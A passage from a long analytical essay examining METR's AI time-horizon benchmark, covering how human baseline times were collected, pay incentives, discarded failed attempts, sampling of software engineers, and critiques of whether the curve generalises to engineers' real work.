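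Mertens and colleagues make the same point about growth. They calculate that the length of task at which leading models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, while success rates rose by eight to ten percentage points a year over the same period. They prefer to measure progress by success rates because, when success falls only slightly as tasks get longer, even a small rise in success rates can produce a very short doubling time.

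#### Why the curve was so flat

Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope in METR's data and found a fall of 1.08 per tenfold increase in human time, four times the fall in their own data. The slopes that METR fits to individual AI systems are steeper still, probably because the 1.08 figure pools strong and weak systems. Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap between the two datasets. Leaving out the shortest tasks in METR's suite, which includes some that take people a few seconds, only reduced the slope to 0.99. Pooling 41 models did not seem to explain why their own curve was flatter, because the curves for single models were, with few exceptions, no steeper.

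The raters' time estimates are a more serious worry, because random errors in human time flatten a success curve. In a simulation, the median error had to be a factor of 5.5 to flatten METR's slope to the one Mertens and colleagues found, and they consider errors that large implausible. But the simulation left out errors in the success ratings, which also flatten the curve. If a fifth of those ratings were wrong at random, the slope near 50% would shrink by 40%. That wouldn't explain a fourfold gap alone, but errors in the time estimates would flatten the curve further.

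Mertens and colleagues suspect that the nature of the work matters more. METR's tasks mostly have right answers, whereas many tasks in their survey are open-ended and need a wider mix of knowledge. But the slope was also flat for computer and mathematical jobs, at 0.29 per tenfold increase, almost the same as for the whole survey. In about half of the 22 occupation groups, including law, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

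#### How representative the survey was

The survey covers far more kinds of work than METR's suite, and the raters had to confirm that each example was realistic and representative of the task. But Mertens and colleagues narrowed the sample at nearly every stage. They began with 18,786 O*NET tasks and kept the 11,768 for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. They then used GPT-5 to reject examples that needed anything other than text, or any information not in the prompt. Raters chose a task from a list for their occupation, and the results cover only the tasks that someone had completed by July 2026.

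An example is about 150 words long, and the models had to answer in no more than 700. A software developer might therefore be judging a page of text about a job that would take her two days, with no code to run, no files to open and no colleague to ask. Mertens and colleagues reason that the word limit would have hurt performance more on longer tasks and so made the curve steeper. That is fair about the limit, but the format also removes most of what makes a task long, including the chain of steps in which an early mistake can ruin the later ones. Their own theory is that a curve is steeper when longer tasks have more interdependent steps, so the format may account for part of the curve's flatness.

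This makes the survey weak evidence about how well human time predicts AI success in an engineer's job. But it shows that a wide sample of tasks that experienced workers recognised as their own can produce a curve with almost no predictive power.

SWE-Lancer is an OpenAI benchmark of about 1,400 jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, with real payouts totalling more than $1 million. According to Kwa, OpenAI observed no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded at it. He writes that pay should be a decent proxy for engineers' hours, and that he still doesn't know why the correlation is missing. Clients may be bad at pricing jobs. But the jobs are more realistic than most of METR's tasks in that someone was willing to pay for them.

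### "The curve fits, so it describes engineers' work"

In the invented cases above, METR's curve has a horizon of 120 minutes and fits its own suite equally well whether the horizon for software engineers is 45, 120 or 313 minutes, so the fit can't be a reason to prefer one of these figures.

The inference would be valid with three further assumptions:

- Software engineers would take as long as the baseliners on the same tasks, so that *c* and *k* are both 1. (Knowing *c* and *k* from a separate study would do as well.)
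- At every length, the AI system succeeds as often on engineers' tasks as on METR's.
- Work that passes METR's scoring would also count as a success in the engineers' own workplace.

The assumption about tasks requires only that the AI system's average success rate at each task length be the same on METR's suite as on engineers' work. This would be true if the mix of tasks were the same, or if the mix were different but the system did equally well on every kind of task. Both possibilities can be tested, but that would require collecting data on engineers' work.

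Repeating the analysis on more benchmarks would help only if those benchmarks had different faults. In the comments that Transformer published below his article, Witkin objects that the other benchmarks in METR's comparisons share many of the same problems. For many of them, annotators guessed the human times, and AI companies train their models intensively to do well on all of them. The analysis could fit ten benchmarks of tidy, automatically scored problems very well and still not show how much of an engineer's work is messy.

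### "The baseliners were unrepresentative, so the curve predicts nothing"

Witkin comes close to this inference. He argues that METR timed too few people, drew them largely from its staff's professional network and paid them by the hour, and he concludes that nobody can learn anything meaningful from the benchmark. A reader replied that the chart clearly contains some signal and that the useful question is how far it generalises. Witkin answered that "the proper update is zero", although he accepts the chart as decent evidence that AI is improving at software engineering.

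If the claim is about METR's own tasks, the rescaling argument refutes it. People who take three times as long as everyone else can still take longest on the tasks that are hardest for AI systems, and then their times are as useful for forecasting as anyone's. Witkin's point that expertise compresses the long tasks is an argument about *k*. If the compression followed the rule exactly, it would change the horizons and the doubling time but not the forecasts.

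Witkin also thinks the human times are too noisy for any signal to survive. Noise is a different problem from bias, because random errors do weaken forecasts. But researchers have measured how well METR's human times predict AI success on held-out tasks, and the times couldn't predict it as well as they do if they were mostly noise. Kwa and colleagues also multiplied every human time by a random factor, based on how much real baseline times vary, and found that this barely changed the date when their trend reaches month-long tasks.

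For the inference to hold on METR's own tasks, the baseliners' times would have to be unrelated to AI success, which METR's data contradict.

If "predicts nothing" refers to engineers' work instead, Witkin is right that nobody can read a horizon off the chart as a number of engineers' hours while *c* and *k* are unknown. But to conclude that the chart predicts nothing about that work, he would have to establish that the baseliners' times carry no information about how long engineers would take, or that success on METR's tasks carries none about success on engineers' tasks. He doesn't establish either. His best evidence is that METR's maintainers were five to 18 times faster than its contractors, which suggests that the correction could be large.

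A time horizon that needs a large correction can still be informative. Suppose, for illustration, that *k* is 1, the tasks are comparable, and *c* could be anything from 1/18 to 2. A two-hour horizon would then mean between about seven minutes and four hours of an engineer's time. That range is too wide for planning a team's work, but it rules out both a few seconds and a week.

The curve might still be useless for engineers' work even if the baseliners were a perfectly random sample of engineers, because human time might predict AI success on that work as weakly as it did in the survey by Mertens and colleagues.

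## How the benchmark's human times were collected

METR lists a human time of 56 minutes for the data-conversion task from HCAST, the main source of its longer tasks. Somebody who worked with such files every day might have needed 20 minutes, and somebody else might have given up. This time therefore depends on whom METR recruited, how it paid them and what it did with failed attempts. Each of these choices could make the human times longer or shorter than those of software engineers.

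### Recruitment

Nathan Witkin, citing METR's paper on HCAST, reports in Transformer that 140 people made 563 attempts, or about four each. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks. They typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities.

People METR's staff know professionally are probably better than most engineers at the self-contained technical problems that METR's staff write. If so, the human times and the horizons are too short for engineers in general. Thomas Kwa says in his note for METR that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster than the baseliners, which would make the times and horizons too long for them.

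METR acknowledges that the human times are too long because the baseliners lacked context. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to forward a network port. Someone who did these things every week could skip the reminders. Lack of context can add much more time in an unfamiliar codebase, as it did for METR's contractors compared with maintainers.

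For the very short SWAA tasks, METR instead timed its own employees in a web app built for the purpose. The clock started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they answered. METR's usual set-up adds anything from a few seconds to tens of seconds, which would make the timing of a two-second task useless. The HCAST times include this overhead, so the shortest HCAST tasks look longer relative to SWAA tasks than they really are.

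### Pay

Witkin reports that baseliners earned between $50 and $100 an hour, plus two possible bonuses. Anyone who completed a task received half their hourly rate times the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person to complete it also received their full hourly rate times that average.

Suppose four people on $80 an hour attempt a task and spend an average of one hour on it:

| Result | Time spent | Total pay | Pay per hour |
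|---|---|---|---|
| Completes it fastest | 30 minutes | $160 | $320 |
| Completes it | 1 hour | $120 | $120 |
| Completes it | 2 hours | $200 | $100 |
| Gives up | 30 minutes | $40 | $80 |

Witkin objects that baseliners earned more the longer they took, which would make the human times too long. The table partly supports him, since the slowest person earns the most from this task. But the fastest person earns $160 in half an hour and has 90 minutes left for something else. Whether working slowly earns a baseliner more overall depends on whether METR has more tasks to offer or the baseliner has other well-paid work.

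The speed bonus has the opposite effect. A salaried engineer doesn't usually triple her hourly earnings by finishing before three colleagues, so she may hurry less than a baseliner. It's hard to say which incentive mattered more.

An experiment could settle whether people with different incentives would finish faster, as Witkin predicts. In the comments published by Transformer, a reader suggested that he write down this prediction and take it to METR or another research group to test. Witkin said he would consider it. The simplest experiment would be to pay a second group a fixed fee for each completed task and compare the two groups' times.

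### From several attempts to one human time

METR records the baseliners' screens and audio so a reviewer can check for cheating, such as using forbidden AI tools. An attempt counts as a success if it reaches the task's target score. METR then discards failed attempts and any that broke the rules.

Kwa and colleagues had 286 successful attempts left after this step. They give the original number of attempts as 558 in one place, including RE-Bench, and as about 460 in another, so the success rate was either 51% or about 62%. The SWAA tasks were much easier, with 236 successes in 249 attempts.

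Witkin divides the 286 successes by the 97 HCAST tasks and gets about three people per task. However, 21 of those tasks had no usable timings, so the others averaged closer to four successes each. He suspects that the easy tasks had more successes than average, which seems likely. For the larger suite in Time Horizon 1.1, Nguyen and Fithian say that about four attempts per task was typical, and some of those attempts would have failed.

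The last step is to take the geometric mean of the completion times. For example, if three people completed the data-conversion task in 28, 56 and 112 minutes (invented times), the geometric mean would be 56 minutes and the ordinary average about 65. Kwa estimates that using ordinary averages would raise METR's human times by about 25%.

METR chose the geometric mean because it predicts AI success better, which makes it the better choice for claim A. Completion times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), and one very slow person can distort an ordinary average. But a manager budgeting for three engineers needs their total time, which is 196 minutes, or an average of 65 each. She would underestimate the cost if she used the geometric mean.

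#### Counting only the successes

Suppose two more people attempted the task, and each gave up after 75 minutes. METR's method would exclude them and still give a human time of 56 minutes. But only two of the five people finished within 75 minutes, so the median time for all five must be longer than 75 minutes.

Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use survival analysis, which counts these patients as having survived "at least this long" instead of leaving them out. Kwa says that treating failed attempts the same way would increase METR's human times. Leaving out failed attempts therefore makes the horizons too short.

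Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts for two reasons. To learn how people's chance of success on each task rises with the time they spend, METR would have needed far more attempts than it could easily collect. They also wanted to exclude failures with causes that don't apply to AI systems. Some baseliners lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption.

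Boredom is a good reason to discard an attempt. Discarding attempts for lack of expertise is more doubtful if the aim is to describe software engineers at large, because many of them would lack it too. Without those attempts, METR measures how long a task takes people who can do it.

The bias is probably largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded. Kwa and colleagues have less confidence in those human times and think they may be too low. If so, METR would also be underestimating how fast AI systems are improving, because the recorded times would understate how much longer the long tasks are than the short ones.

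### Tasks without a usable timing

In the original paper, 21 of 169 tasks (12%) had an estimated human time. In the 228-task suite, the share was 29% (about 66 tasks), according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR either had no timings for these tasks or considered its timings invalid, for example because too few people had succeeded.

The original estimates drew on how long similar tasks had taken and how long someone had taken when checking the task under looser conditions. Both could make an estimate too short, because the similar tasks were ones that baseliners had completed, and the checker may already have known something about the task. An expert could also make an estimate too long by allowing too much time for mistakes.

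Estimates are most common for the longest tasks, which are the ones that test the newest AI systems. METR had timed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The times for the other 26 (84%) are estimates, compared with about 20% for shorter tasks. Kwa relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in the estimates for long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. The same problem may affect the tasks METR added in November 2026, which Newsroom America describes as "estimated to take humans far longer".

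The human time for RE-Bench tasks is eight hours because METR gave people eight hours to get the best score they could. An AI agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Unlike the HCAST baseliners, these people could use AI tools, so their scores may be higher than they would have managed alone. That would set a harder standard for the AI agents and make their horizons too short.

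### The baseliners' own time horizon

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for AI systems. It was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task.

In the same paper, OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Taken literally, this would mean that o3 had already surpassed the professionals whose times set the scale.

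Kwa and colleagues reject that reading. They consider the 1.5 hours artificially low because METR was trying to collect successful attempts, and its pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task that would probably earn them more.

The pay rules make this explanation plausible. A baseliner on $80 an hour might be stuck and think that another 90 minutes would give her an even chance of success. If the average time on the task is an hour, she can expect $120 in wages and half of a $40 bonus for those 90 minutes, or about $93 an hour. She would earn $120 an hour on a one-hour task she was sure to complete. She therefore has a financial reason to give up and switch tasks, which an AI agent does not have. Giving up counts as a failure when her horizon is calculated.

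This can't explain all the failures, since some people lacked the expertise. But an employed engineer can ask a colleague for help, and can't abandon a bug after half an hour for one that pays better. The 1.5-hour figure is therefore a poor estimate of what engineers can reliably do at work.

METR's human times come only from successful attempts, so a human time of two hours does not mean that a typical baseliner could finish the task in two hours. According to the baseliners' success curve, fewer than half of the attempts at such tasks succeeded. AI systems are scored on every attempt, so a system that METR reports as completing half of all two-hour tasks is succeeding more often than the baseliners did.

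### Can a few people per task stand for all engineers?

Witkin argues that nobody can generalise to all software engineers from about three people per task, recruited from one social network, and he calls the attempt "unscientific in the extreme". He objects that the sample is both small and biased, and a larger sample would not in itself remove the bias.

The reanalysis by ErnestScribbler puts the typical difference between people at a factor of 2.3. Take this to be one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, so that about two thirds of people are between 2.3 times faster and 2.3 times slower than the typical person. (This fits Kwa's estimate for ordinary averages. With three people per task and that much variation, one would expect ordinary averages to be about 26% higher than geometric means.)

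If the errors are independent, the typical error in a geometric mean of *n* times is a factor of

2.3^(1/√*n*)

For three people, the typical error is a factor of 2.3^0.577, or about 1.6. Over 100 tasks with three people each, *n* is 300 and the typical error in the overall level of the human times falls to a factor of 1.05. The error is smaller because people who were unusually fast on some tasks mostly offset people who were unusually slow on others.

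Suppose also that METR's network consists of people who are 1.5 times as fast as engineers at large (an invented figure). This error is the same for everyone, so it doesn't shrink:

| Times in the average | Typical random error | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one task | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Three people, one task | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Three people on each of five tasks | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| Three people on each of 100 tasks | 1.05 | 1.5 |

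The errors aren't fully independent, because each baseliner attempted about four tasks and a fast person may be fast on all of them. But even if everyone had a fixed speed and only 100 people had contributed, the error across the suite would be a factor of about 1.09.

Witkin is therefore right that three people are too few to establish the human time of a particular task. They are also too few when only a handful of timed tasks are relevant, as with the longest tasks in the suite. For the suite as a whole, the network METR hires through matters far more than the number of people, because hiring 10,000 more people through the same network would still leave the human times too short by a factor of 1.5.

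METR's published replies mostly concern random error. Kwa concedes in his note that METR has few timings per task and, for some tasks, only estimates, but he considers this "statistically ok" because adding independent noise to the human times had little effect on the results. The calculation above supports him, but it is not evidence that the baseliners resemble other engineers.

He claims much less about shared bias. He says that different conventions for human times could change the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, that METR had to make judgement calls, and that the most important thing was to be consistent. Consistency protects some comparisons, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor does not change the ratio between two systems' horizons.

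Kwa also explains that METR did the least work it could to establish a sufficiently robust result, because building tasks and timing people were both very expensive. Kwa and colleagues collected 2,529 hours of human attempts, which at $50 to $100 an hour comes to between about $126,000 and $253,000 before bonuses. METR most wanted to know the growth rate and the date when AI systems would reach month-long tasks, and cared less about the exact horizon of any one system. That is a reasonable defence of the growth rate, but an engineering manager who wants to know what a two-hour horizon means for her team also needs the horizon itself to be right.

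### Recalculating the horizons with uncertain human times

In a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler took the uncertainty in the human times, which METR's confidence intervals leave out, and carried it through to the horizons and doubling times. (AI wrote practically all of the code, and ErnestScribbler has published it for others to check.)

Including random uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals for the horizons only 14% wider, because the existing intervals were already so wide. The squares of independent errors add, and 1.14² is about 1 + 0.55², so the uncertainty from human times is roughly half as large as the uncertainty that METR already reports.

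Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%; METR had predicted an increase. A two-hour horizon would become 154 to 176 minutes. METR's decision to discard failures therefore changes the horizons more than its use of geometric means does, and both make them shorter.

The largest effect, a factor of 2.3, came from a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. An error that large is very unlikely to arise by chance in a group of more than 100 people, but it could arise if METR's network selects for speed or if the lack of context slows everyone down.

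Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as we would expect if the errors affected *c* but left *k* close to 1.

ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger baseliners may have attempted the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time and that the available data cannot test. If the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, people like the one-hour group would need 16 hours for an "eight-hour" task. The range from one hour to eight would then contain four doublings instead of three, so *k* over that range would be 4/3. A doubling time of 120 days would become 90, which means AI systems would be improving faster than METR's chart shows.

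A similar effect could occur even if METR had assigned people to tasks at random. Nearly everyone succeeds at the shortest tasks, so nearly everyone's time counts. If only the faster half succeeded at the longest tasks, then with a spread of 2.3 the people whose times counted would be about 1.9 times as fast as the whole group. This is an extreme case, because success depends on more than speed. An analysis that counts failures should correct for part of this effect, but it can't correct for stronger people choosing harder tasks.

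ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this. The baseliners attempted about four tasks each, so a record of who attempted which task would let a researcher compare the same people on short and long tasks.

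## Defining and sampling the population of software engineers

Judging whether METR's baseliners resemble software engineers requires specifying which software engineers. The term covers at least five groups, and an AI system could have a different time horizon against each.

| Group | A question it suits | Likely speed compared with METR's baseliners |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the occupation | How does AI compare with the whole workforce? | Unclear: probably less skilled, but they know their own code |
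| Experienced professionals | Could AI do a senior engineer's work? | Perhaps similar on unfamiliar code, faster on their own |
| New hires and freelancers on an unfamiliar project | Should a company give a job to a contractor or to an AI system? | Similar or somewhat slower |
| People who maintain the code | Could AI take over work from those who do it now? | Five to 18 times as fast in one small test |
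| Staff of AI laboratories | How much could AI speed up AI research? | Faster, according to METR's Thomas Kwa |

The groups overlap, because an engineer with 15 years' experience may maintain her own team's code but be a newcomer to another team's. Whether she counts as a maintainer depends on the task, so researchers can't identify maintainers from CVs.

METR says its times describe newcomers to a project, "like a new hire or freelance contractor". But its baseliners are probably more skilled than the average engineer, and Kwa and colleagues tried to match them with suitable tasks. A human time of two hours is therefore closest to the time a strong specialist would need in her first week on a project.

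### Contractors and maintainers on the same code

METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers used five recent issues (requests to fix or change something) from one of its internal code repositories. METR's staff had to resolve these issues anyway, and the solutions could not have been in the AI systems' training data. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so Kwa and colleagues split it, making six issues in total.

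The maintainers took five minutes on three of the six issues, 20 minutes on two and almost four hours on the last. Kwa and colleagues have contractors' times for only four, and one of those is for a slightly different version of the issue. The smallest gap was on a 20-minute issue that took a contractor 113 minutes, five to six times as long. But that contractor's solution scored only 0.25 out of 1, meaning it needed changes before the maintainers could merge it. A finished solution would have taken longer, so the low end of the range of five to 18 times is probably too low.

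Maintainers scored the AI systems' solutions in the same way, as if reviewing a colleague's work. GPT-4o, o1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made between five and 12 attempts at each issue. The table shows their average scores on the four issues that both groups of people attempted, alongside forecasts from success curves. The forecasts use Kwa and colleagues' horizons for these systems (9, 39 and 29 minutes) and assume a slope *b* of 0.6.

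| AI system | Forecast from maintainers' times | Forecast from contractors' times | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

The contractors' times give much better forecasts for all three systems. Kwa and colleagues say more cautiously that the AI systems' results are "not inconsistent" with the contractors' times. Their caution is justified because there are only four issues. For example, o1 scored at least 0.85 on the two issues that contractors finished fastest and zero on the other two, but that split would occur by chance one time in six.

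The AI systems and the contractors also struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques the code relied on, and one of their questions was "what is DVC?" (a program for managing data). The AI systems knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. One issue called for simple comments in ten Python files. It took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and the AI systems never completed it in about 30 attempts. In a project that used only familiar tools, contractors might work much faster while the AI systems had just as much trouble. The contractors' times would then predict AI success less well.

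Suppose contractors take five times as long as maintainers on every task. An AI system with a two-hour horizon measured against contractors then has a 24-minute horizon measured against maintainers. Both figures describe the same ability, because the tasks that take a contractor two hours are the ones that take a maintainer 24 minutes, and the system completes half of them. The two-hour figure is relevant to a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer, and the 24-minute figure to a company whose own team would otherwise do the work.

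tuesdaybornwhale, in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, a blog post, argues that this experiment should have led Kwa and colleagues to conclude that they were measuring the wrong thing. Most software development depends on context, so to forecast when AI will automate programming jobs, METR should compare it with people who have that context. The post recommends replacing the suite with tasks that need as much context as an ordinary job, and timing people who already know the code.

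That is the right comparison for the jobs of existing employees, though not for work that a company would give to a freelancer. It is also hard to carry out. Any competent specialist can attempt one of METR's self-contained tasks, but perhaps two people in the world know a particular company's billing code well. With one or two times per task, METR couldn't tell a slow task from a slow person. (METR has since studied open-source developers working in their own repositories, as the post acknowledges.)

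### What a representative sample needs

Baltes and Ralph (2020), in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, define a sample's representativeness as how closely it resembles the population in the properties that matter to the study. A sample can therefore be representative in one respect and biased in another. For example, METR's baseliners might match the world's engineers in years of experience but work much faster.

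To draw a representative sample, a researcher would first define the population precisely, for example as "people employed mainly to write software in Germany in 2026". "Software engineers" is too vague because it leaves open whether to count a data scientist who writes code every day, a manager who only reviews it, or a student with a part-time job.

The researcher then needs a sampling frame, which is a list of the population to choose people from. The phone book was the traditional frame for a city's households, and the staff list is the frame for the engineers at one company.

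Choosing names from the list at random prevents the researcher from favouring people who are easy to reach, but a small random sample can miss a whole group by chance. If 5% of engineers specialise in security, a random sample of 30 has a 21% chance of including none of them. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the list into groups, here by experience, country and specialism, and choosing people at random within each one.

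If the researcher takes equal numbers from strata of unequal size, she has to weight the results by each group's share of the population. Suppose that 20% of engineers often work with the kind of file in METR's data-conversion task and finish it in 30 minutes, while the other 80% take 90 minutes. With ten people from each group and no weights, the geometric mean is 52 minutes. With the right weights, it is 72. (All these figures are invented.)

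Some of the people a researcher chooses will refuse to take part, and their reasons may be related to their speed. METR's tasks can take a whole working day and pay $50 to $100 an hour, whereas Kwa and colleagues put the average pay of an engineer at Google's L4 job grade at about $144 an hour. Engineers who earn that much have little reason to accept, and if they are also faster than average, the measured human times will be too long.

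The researcher should record how many people refuse in each stratum, and ask those who refuse for a few facts about their work so that she can compare them with those who accept. Baltes and Ralph recommend reminders and incentives for questionnaires, and suggest that open-source contributors might respond better to a donation to a project than to a small cash payment. A day of timed programming takes much more effort than a questionnaire, so refusals would be a bigger problem.

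### Why software engineering researchers rarely do this

Baltes and Ralph reviewed 120 papers from four leading software engineering journals and conferences, choosing five at random from each outlet for each year from 2014 to 2019. They found 204 occasions on which researchers had selected people, code or other material to study.

The researchers deliberately chose items that suited their purpose on 149 of these occasions (73%) and used whatever was convenient on another 23. They selected at random on only 17, and on 11 of those they drew from a larger sample that was not itself random, which leaves six (3% of the total) without that problem. The review also covers seven samples from user studies, in which researchers typically give people tasks and questionnaires, and none of the seven was random.

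The main reason, according to Baltes and Ralph, is that good sampling frames don't exist. Nobody has a list of all the world's software developers, or even of those in one country. The nearest substitutes are the user lists of GitHub, where programmers share code, and Stack Overflow, where they answer each other's questions. Both lists leave out engineers who never use the site. A random sample of Microsoft's developers might represent Microsoft, which is not a typical company.

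Without a list of software engineers to sample from, researchers often find participants through other people. METR, for example, recruited through its employees' professional networks. Baltes and Ralph warn that referral samples over-represent well-connected people and can be confined to one small, closely linked group.

They suggest that respondent-driven sampling could help. Researchers start with a varied set of people who don't know each other, let each person recruit only about three others, and continue for many rounds, perhaps 20. The researchers then use a statistical model to correct for well-connected people being easier to reach. Medical researchers have used the method to study people who inject drugs, who don't appear on any list either. Critics say its confidence intervals are too narrow. It would at least have let METR reach engineers whom nobody on its staff knew.

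Baltes and Ralph don't think every study needs a random sample, and they call it "capricious" to dismiss research for lacking one. They explain that a large and varied sample can support a claim that two things go together, because it's unlikely to have missed a big group for which the pattern fails. But it can't support a specific figure for the population, because the sample may contain groups in the wrong proportions.

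Times from varied baseliners could therefore be good evidence that the tasks that take engineers longest are also the hardest for AI systems, but much weaker evidence that a particular task takes the average engineer 56 minutes.

### Why more tasks cannot replace more people

METR could make its suite ten times as large and time the same people on the new tasks. A simple model of completion times shows what that would achieve:

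log₂ T = overall average + task + person + person-by-task

The task term is positive for tasks that take everybody longer, and the person term is positive for people who are slow at everything. The person-by-task term covers the remaining differences, such as when a security specialist is fast on security tasks but slow on machine learning. When each person attempts each task only once, this term also includes luck.

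Suppose that *n* people each attempt *m* tasks, spread evenly over a fixed suite. Let *P* be the variance of the person term and *Q* the variance of the person-by-task term. The error in the overall level of the human times then has a variance of

*P*/*n* + *Q*/(*n* × *m*)

Increasing *n* shrinks both parts, but increasing *m*, the number of tasks per person, shrinks only the second. If the three people METR hires happen to be fast, they will also be fast on the next thousand tasks.

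ErnestScribbler's typical difference between people, a factor of 2.3, combines the person and person-by-task terms. Suppose that each accounts for half of the variance. In every row of this table, 100 tasks get three attempts each:

| People | Tasks per person | Total attempts | Typical error in the overall level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | a factor of 1.41 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | a factor of 1.12 |
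| 300 | 1 | 300 | a factor of 1.05 |

The work is the same in all three cases, but the error is much smaller with more people. With only three people, even a thousand tasks each would leave a typical error of 1.4.

A suite of a thousand tasks would narrow METR's confidence intervals, because the intervals reflect uncertainty from its choice of tasks. Readers could easily mistake the narrower intervals for better knowledge of engineers.

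The size of the person term matters a lot here. *Individual Differences Limit Predicting Well-being and Productivity Using Software Repositories* (2021) tried to predict developers' daily output, measured by commits (saved changes to the code), lines of code and files changed. The model's general predictors, including developers' well-being and activity, explained 3% of the variation. When the model also allowed for differences between developers, it explained 52%. That suggests a large person term, although the developers' jobs presumably differed too, so some of the variation may come from their tasks.

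*Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015), a review, mentions an experiment in which individual performance differed by as much as 28 to 1. This ratio is much larger than 2.3 because it compares extremes. If one standard deviation is a factor of 2.3, the slowest person in a group of 25 to 30 would typically take about 28 times as long as the fastest.

To separate the person term from the person-by-task term, a researcher needs data on the same people doing several of the same tasks. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020), for example, analyses work by developers on a common set of ten tasks. The record that ErnestScribbler has requested from METR would allow at least a rough estimate.

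The error formula treats the people as a random sample of the target population, so it leaves out any bias shared by people in METR's network.

The person-by-task term has a similar problem. It averages out to zero if people get their tasks at random, but employers give most jobs to engineers who know the code. Knowing the code apparently made METR's maintainers between five and 18 times faster, which is between 2.3 and 4.2 doublings. So even if METR gave its current tasks to a perfect random sample of the world's engineers, it would only learn how fast they work as newcomers to the code.

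### A fixed reference group or a sample of the population

METR's baseliners are a convenience sample, which is a common fault in the human baselines used in AI evaluations. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review in which Wei and colleagues found widespread problems with these baselines, including small or convenience samples, different test questions for people and models, and no reporting of uncertainty. METR does better on the last two, because it gives people and AI systems the same tasks and publishes confidence intervals, though these leave out the uncertainty about people.

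Wei and colleagues responded with a checklist for reporting human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a similar standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, calls for developers to report how many people took part, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked in, and any differences between the human and AI tests. These details let readers tell which group an AI system is being compared with, whether or not that group is representative.

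METR may need only a well-described group to track AI progress. People rate engines in horsepower without asking whether James Watt's horses were typical. Romero and colleagues also use this example, and point out that many units of measurement rest on agreement about a familiar reference point. If the baseliners stay the same, an AI system whose horizon rises from one hour to two has improved, whoever the baseliners are.

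A projected date can also change fairly little when different people are used for comparison. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, defines the horizon as the task length at which an AI system's success curve crosses the baseliners' curve. In a comment, its author recalculates the results assuming that people with better incentives would do about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon becomes 35.9 minutes, but the projected date at which AI reaches human level moves only from early to late 2026.

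However, this only works if the reference group stays fixed, and METR's could drift as it times new tasks with new people or relies on estimates. METR (2026) says it has already updated the task suite, for Time Horizon 1.1, without rigid selection criteria. The description "skilled professionals with about five years' experience" is also too loose for another laboratory to recruit an equivalent group.

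METR could check for drift by having new baseliners repeat some old tasks. If the new group took 48 minutes on tasks that took the original group 60, METR would multiply the new group's times on new tasks by 1.25. Examiners do something similar to keep scores comparable from one year's test to the next.

Romero and colleagues argue that claims about "human level" depend on which humans the researchers tested. They welcome METR's use of human time as a more meaningful way to compare AI systems with people, but call its sample "very specific" and biased, as they think every human sample is. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) suggest comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and reporting the percentage of those adults that a system outperforms.

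That population makes sense for testing attention or memory, but most adults could never write custom code for a graphics processor. Many software engineers couldn't either, which is a problem for METR's definition of human time. METR averages only successful attempts, and an engineer who will never finish has no completion time to include. An estimate for the whole occupation would need two numbers, such as "30% of engineers can do this within eight hours, and those who succeed typically take two hours".

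Romero and colleagues avoid the problem by rating each question according to the share of the world's population that could answer it. On a base-10 scale, a question that 10% of people could answer is at level 1, and one that 1% could answer is at level 2. Since nobody has tested the whole world, they give a language model a description of a group of test-takers and the group's actual results, and ask it to estimate the result for everyone. They report that their best method had low errors when checked against subgroups with known results. But their data come mostly from school and reasoning tests, so those checks provide little evidence of how accurate the method would be for day-long programming tasks.

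A fixed group is good enough for tracking whether AI systems are improving on METR's tasks, provided that METR describes the group fully and checks it for drift. But to say how many hours of software engineers' work an AI system can do, METR would need to sample the engineers in question. It could time a random sample of them on part of the existing suite and estimate *c* and *k*, the two numbers that convert baseliners' times into the engineers' times.

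If 30 engineers each attempted ten tasks, random error would usually shift the estimate of their overall level by less than 25% in either direction, under the same assumptions as in the table above. This would take 300 attempts, compared with more than 800 for METR's original suite.

The world's software engineers would be the hardest population to sample, because there is no list of them. An engineering manager with 500 colleagues has a complete list in the payroll system and could easily choose 30 of them at random. But all 30 would be new to METR's tasks, so she would have to time them on their own code to find out how an AI system compares with them in their own jobs.

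## How benchmark tasks differ from engineers' work

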